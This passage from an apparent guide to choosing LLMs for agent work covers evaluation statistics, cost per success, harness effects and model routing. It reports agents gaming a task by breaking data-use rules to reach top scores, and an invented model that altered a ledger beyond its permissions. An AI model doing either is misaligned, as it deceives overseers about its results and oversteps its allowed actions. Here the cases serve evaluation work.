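PACE predicts average success on four benchmarks in one harness. Song and colleagues did not test whether it works in other harnesses or for other kinds of agent, and changing the harness can change how the leading models rank.

They also did not test very long tasks. A model's rank can change as tasks of the same kind get longer, as it did on SkillHorizon, so a set of items that predicts success at one length may not predict it at another.

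An average success rate also does not show how reliably an agent repeats its successes. PACE is meant to predict the same score for two agents with equal averages, even if only one of them completes the same tasks every time.

Finally, the four benchmarks score agents on completing tasks. They don't test whether an agent recognises an impossible task, respects a rule that blocks the last step or reports honestly that work remains. The results of *AgentAbstain* suggest that success at completing tasks is a poor guide to whether a model holds back when it should.

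In principle, the same method could predict these qualities. Researchers would first have to measure them by running a dozen or more models as agents, and the pool would have to contain single-turn items that reflect them. No one can know in advance whether such items exist. A question about the next step in a half-finished run might reveal a tendency to stop early, but a mathematics problem probably wouldn't.

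Records of how agents behave during a run may provide information that single-turn scores lack. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026), which builds on PACE, scores models on specific operations within their runs as well as on single-turn benchmarks. Using both kinds of score improved predictions of results on held-out banking tasks. The operation scores require running the agents, so this approach gives up part of the saving that makes single-turn tests attractive.

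## How to choose a model for a given agent task

Public scores don't cover every quality an agent needs, so a developer has to test models on the actual work before choosing one. The procedure has six steps: describe the work, set minimum requirements, shortlist models from public results, test them in the intended harness, compare costs, and test again when the model or harness changes.

### Describing the work and setting limits

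A useful task description includes how many steps typical and long runs take, which tools the agent needs, who checks the result, how much harm a mistake could do and whether it can be undone. In the expense task, a wrong line in the list takes an accountant a few minutes to correct, while an altered ledger may go unnoticed until an audit.

The minimum requirements follow from this description. If cost or speed is critical, OpenAI's *Model selection* advises setting thresholds before testing and dropping models that don't meet them. Setting the thresholds early also stops developers from adjusting them later to suit a model they already prefer.

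Serious rule violations, such as changing the ledger or leaking an employee's private data, should exclude a model. If violations only lower an average score, a model can offset leaks with tidy formatting. Violations can even raise a score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), coding agents were asked to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores.

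Before excluding a model, the developer should read the run to check that the test wasn't at fault. A clean record is weaker evidence, since after 60 runs without a violation the true rate could still be nearly 5%. If that risk is too high, the developer should make the action impossible, for example by giving the agent read-only access to the ledger.

### How the work determines the weights

The table divides 100 points among the four criteria for each of three jobs, using weights based on judgement rather than measurement. In the first job, an agent answers questions about orders and issues refunds under strict rules, usually within ten steps. In the second, it changes a large program, a task that would take a skilled person a day. In the third, it investigates why a product sells badly in one region and writes a report.

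| Criterion | Customer service | Day-long coding | Open-ended research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Extended reasoning | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Tool calling | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Exhaustion resistance | 10 | 35 | 25 |

In customer service, a wrong refund reaches the customer at once and the same requests come in every day, so pass^k matters more than the average success rate. Long reasoning has little value when most cases are routine and a customer is waiting.

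The coding run is long enough for compaction and early stopping to matter, and the agent will have to recover from many failed commands. Its edits remain in files, and automated tests and a reviewer can catch ordinary mistakes before anyone uses the program. Instruction following therefore matters less, but deleting a production database would still rule a model out.

In the research task, the agent has to decide what to look for and when it has enough evidence. No program can check its conclusions, so a mistake is likely to reach the reader. Resistance to exhaustion also matters, because the agent's findings may exist only in its context.

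These weights are more useful for planning the test than for calculating an overall score, because a realistic task already requires all four capabilities. In about half of the customer service test cases, the correct outcome should depend on a rule. At least a third of the coding test cases should be long enough to trigger compaction.

### Drawing up a shortlist

Anthropic's *Choosing the right model* suggests starting with a cheap, fast model for simple, high-volume work and upgrading if it falls short. For complex work, it recommends starting with a strong model and reducing costs later. It also says that changing the effort setting is often better than switching models.

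Anthropic's *Claude models explained* favors starting with the most capable model, partly because when a smaller model fails, it is harder to tell whether the model or the setup is at fault. OpenAI likewise suggests starting most new agent projects with GPT-6 Astra and moving to a smaller model only if speed or cost justifies it. Both companies have a commercial interest in this advice, but the argument about faulty setups is sound. If the strongest model also fails, the problem may be in the tools, the instructions or the grader.

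A shortlist should include a recent small model. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, at a cost of $1.33. Three months earlier, GPT-5.5 had scored 84.4% at a cost of $33.27.

The most relevant public results come from agent benchmarks with tools and run lengths similar to those of the task. Small leads on these benchmarks mean little because scores vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and the best and worst scores of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A screening tool such as PACE can shorten a long list of models, but it can't separate models that perform similarly.

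A leaderboard can also point to the wrong models. *Which local model should I use for tool calling?* describes Docker's search for a small model to run a shopping-cart assistant on a local computer. Docker first tried two specialised tool-calling models from the Berkeley leaderboard. They called tools in response to "Hi there!", tried to remove items from an empty cart and often ignored the results of their calls.

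Trying models by hand was slow and gave inconsistent results, so Docker spent a couple of days building its own test. Each case listed several acceptable sequences of tool calls, and the agent had five rounds to finish. Docker ran 3,570 cases on 21 models and scored their choice of tools from 0 to 1. The two specialised models scored 0.57 and 0.48, and the general-purpose Qwen3 14B scored 0.97, about the same as GPT-4. But Qwen3 took about 142 seconds per interaction, compared with under five for GPT-4, so a limit on response time would have ruled it out. These models are now old, but the method is still a good example for a small team.

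### Testing in the intended harness

The test set should come from real work and include more than ordinary tasks:

- Short and long versions of the same task.
- Tool failures, some that disappear on a second attempt and some that persist.
- The same rule check early and late in a run.
- Tasks that the agent should leave partly unfinished, with matching versions in which it may finish, as in Unfinished-Bench.
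- Repeated runs of some tasks.

Developers should compare models in the harness they intend to use, since a different harness can reverse the ranking, as it did on ShellBench. The change was far larger than on ShellBench for 26 tasks with images in *Harness-Bench* (2026), where Kimi K3 scored 60.9 in Claude Code and 28.1 in Codex, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.0 in Claude Code and 70.5 in Codex.

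Such large effects may be exceptions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated the runs without changes. Switching harnesses usually changed about as many outcomes as running the same harness again. But one harness, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. A developer can't know in advance which pairings of model and harness will show such large differences.

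The instructions also need attention before any comparison of models. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on scientific tasks that required the agent to find and operate a specialist model. The amount of information the agent received about the specialist model mattered more than the agent's size or time limit. A developer who doesn't check the instructions first may pay for a larger model to compensate for information missing from the prompt.

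A developer who adjusts the prompt during testing must hold some tasks back for the final test. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) describes an automated search for a cheaper customer-support setup. The search switched the model from Claude Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 at low effort and rewrote the prompt based on failed cases. The new setup scored 98.9% on the tickets used in the search but 90.5% on 14 held-out tickets. The original setup scored 78.6% on those 14 and cost about five times as much. The evidence for the lower cost is convincing, but the evidence for higher accuracy is weaker because the difference on the held-out tickets amounts to fewer than two tickets.

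### How many tasks and runs

Suppose model A completes 60 of 100 tasks and model B completes 70 of a different 100. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p on n tasks as

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

which is 4.9 percentage points for A and 4.6 for B. The standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.6²), or 6.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so B's lead is 10 points, plus or minus 13. B could be 23 points better than A or 3 points worse.

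Running both models on the same tasks usually narrows this interval. Tasks that both complete, or both fail, don't show which model is better, so only the disagreements matter. If B alone completes b tasks and A alone completes a, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(a + b − (b − a)² / n) / n.

With b = 15 and a = 5, the lead is still 10 points, but the standard error falls to 4.4 and the interval runs from about 1.5 to 18.5. The benefit depends on the models tending to fail the same tasks. If B alone completes 25 tasks and A alone completes 15, the interval is 10 plus or minus 12 points, barely narrower than with separate tasks.

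The same quantities show how many tasks a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the usual 95% level, the number of tasks per model is roughly

n = 7.84 × v / d²,

where v is the variance of the difference for one task. For 60% against 70%, v is 0.45 with separate tasks, which gives about 350 per model. With shared tasks and the first pattern of disagreement, v is 0.19 and about 150 are enough. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates this kind of calculation.

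Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more tasks. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. One run on each of 100 tasks gives a standard error of 5.0 points, while five runs on each of 20 tasks, also 100 runs in total, give 7.6. Five runs on each of 50 tasks give 4.8, only slightly better than one run on each of 100 tasks, despite using 250 runs.

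Measuring consistency still requires some repeated runs. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, 42% of configurations finished in some runs and not in others, and comparing configurations reliably took about five runs of each. Detecting small differences on a single task takes far more runs. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings of agent and model by the average of three runs, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the benefit of a larger model would have taken about 21 runs of each.

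### Cost per success and the cost of failure

The simplest way to compare models is by cost per success, which is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) derives this formula from the average number of independent attempts needed for one success. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.40 per run and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $0.90 and succeeds 90% of the time. The cheap model costs $0.80 per success and the expensive one $1.00.

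This calculation assumes that detecting failures costs nothing and that every retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. If the cheap model always fails the same half of the tasks, retrying them adds cost without adding successes. If someone has to check every run, the expensive model is cheaper per success once each check costs more than about 23 cents.

When a person repairs each failure instead of rerunning the task, the average cost per task is

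cost per run + failure rate × cost per failure.

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per success, with free checks | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Cost per success, with a $1 check of every run | $2.80 | $2.11 |
| Cost per task, with a $2 repair of every failure | $1.40 | $1.10 |

The two models cost the same per task when a repair costs $1.25. An undetected failure has no repair cost at first, but the calculation should also include the harm it causes.

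The cost per run also has to be measured in the intended harness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that one model costs $0.08 per run in the pi harness and $1.86 in Claude Code, mainly because of differences in caching. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as pi at similar success rates.

*Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) shows how to combine cost with a minimum standard. Its example agent decides car insurance claims for a fictional company according to a long manual, and it must get all ten test claims right. Each setting had two trials.

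| Model and effort | Correct claims in each trial | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high | 10 and 10 | 15.1 cents |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 10 and 10 | 12.1 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 10 and 10 | 5.0 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 9 and 8 | 5.0 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 and 4 | 1.9 cents |

Sonnet at medium effort was the cheapest setting to meet the standard, and lowering its effort didn't save money. Better caching then reduced its cost to 2.3 cents. But ten claims are too few to establish near-perfect accuracy, since a model that gets 74% of claims right would get all ten right about one time in 20. For a real decision, Lehrburger recommends around 50 cases and at least five trials.

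### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A company tests models A, B and C on the same expense ledgers in the same harness. It requires at least 60% success on full ledgers and at least 80% on tasks that the agent should leave partly unfinished. It excludes any model that changes a ledger. Repairing a failed full ledger costs $20.

| Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
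| 100 short ledgers (20 lines) | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| 100 full ledgers (98 lines) | 94% | 84% | 66% |
| 20 full ledgers, correct in all five runs | 85% | 65% | 30% |
| 50 ledgers with a tool failure | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 50 ledgers to leave partly unfinished | 84% | 92% | 94% |
| Runs that changed the ledger | 8 of 400 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Cost per full ledger | $3.00 | $2.40 | $0.90 |

Model A has the highest success rate on four of the five kinds of test, but it is disqualified because it changed the ledger in eight runs. Seven of those changes came after line 80 and none occurred in the short ledgers, so Model A would have ranked first if the test had used only short ledgers.

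B costs $2.40 to run and fails 16% of the time at $20 per failure, for an expected cost of $5.60 per full ledger. C costs $0.90 to run and fails 34% of the time, for an expected cost of $7.70. B costs $1.50 more to run, so it is worth the extra money if its true success rate is more than 7.5 percentage points higher than C's.

B leads C by 18 points on the full ledgers. B completed 24 that C did not, and C completed 6 that B did not, so the paired interval for the lead runs from about 8 to 28 points and B is the better choice. Treating the two sets of results as separate would leave some doubt, because it gives a wider interval of about 6 to 30. If the company had only short ledgers, C would do the job as well for less money.

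If a short ledger costs a fifth as much as a full one, testing all three models costs about $2,000. B saves $2.10 per full ledger compared with C, so the test pays for itself after about 960 ledgers. A company that processes only 50 ledgers a year should run a smaller test. Starting with the rule checks also saves money, because they could have ruled out A before most of its runs.

### Using more than one model

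The company in the example could send short ledgers to C and full ones to B. This is the easiest way to combine models, because the harness can measure a ledger's length before the run begins.

Another option is to try the cheap model first and fall back to a more capable one when it fails, as AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends. With the earlier $0.40 and $0.90 models, this costs $0.85 per task on average, because half the tasks need a second run. If the expensive model can do everything the cheap one can, the final success rate is 90%, the same as using the expensive model alone. This saves only $0.05 per task, and the cost of detecting failures could cancel that out.

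Changing models within a run can save more. *AgentRouter* (2026) gives the example of a seven-step document workflow whose cost falls from 42 cents to 18, with no measurable loss of quality, when a small model takes over four steps at 3 cents each. By these figures, the four steps originally cost 36 of the 42 cents, so the saving depends on the most expensive steps also being easy. *Agentic Routing* (2026) warns that a cheap step can create recovery costs later in the run.

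Switching models frequently can be expensive because, as Martin notes, a cache works for only one model. If Opus 5 has 100,000 tokens of context in its cache, reading them again costs 5 cents at the prices Lehrburger lists, while Sonnet 5 would have to process the same text from scratch for at least 20 cents. Switching to the cheaper model for one short step would therefore raise the cost. Sub-agents avoid this problem if they need only a small part of the context.

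A cheap model can also do most of the work and ask a stronger one for advice. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as adviser came within 10% of Fable 5's score on a software benchmark at 63% of the price. The arrangement did worse on the insurance claims, where Haiku with an Opus adviser got nine and seven claims right and cost about 11 cents per claim, more than twice as much as Sonnet alone. Haiku got the claims right when it asked for advice, but it decided some borderline ones without asking.

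A cheap model may therefore be unable to detect when it needs help. Lehrburger suggests triggering the consultation with a simple signal, such as the size of the payout. Reminding the model to consult its adviser may also help. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a reminder raised Haiku 4.5's success by about 7 points, made no measurable difference for Sonnet and slightly lowered success for Opus.

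Lehrburger also had Haiku sub-agents collect the facts while Sonnet made the decision from a short list of rules. This cost 1.9 cents per claim and got nine of ten right in both trials. It got the same claim wrong each time because the short list left out an exception in the full manual. Sonnet alone, with better caching, got all ten right for less than half a cent more per claim. A developer should compare any combination of models with the best single model after improving that model's caching and prompt.

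### When to test again

Old instructions can cause errors when you switch to a new model. Martin moved a customer-support agent from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 and deliberately included outdated or conflicting instructions in its prompts. Two contradictory refund rules led Opus 5.5 to withhold four refunds it should have issued. An instruction to reason in a scratchpad led it to write tool calls inside its reasoning on three tickets, so those calls never ran.

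Changes to the harness also call for retesting. OpenAI reports that keeping earlier reasoning and turning on compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

Performance can also change when the developer has changed nothing. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the company hosting a model can alter the software behind it at any time. The work may change too. The programs their agents had written kept only a third of their improvement when tested on flights from the following year.

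A small fixed set of tasks makes regular checks practical. Decagon, a customer-service company, says in an account published by OpenAI that it can quickly run every new model through its evaluations. For the expense agent, such a set might contain ten short ledgers, ten full ones and every case that has caused a serious violation. A new violation is enough to stop the change, but a drop of one or two successes is a reason to run the larger test.
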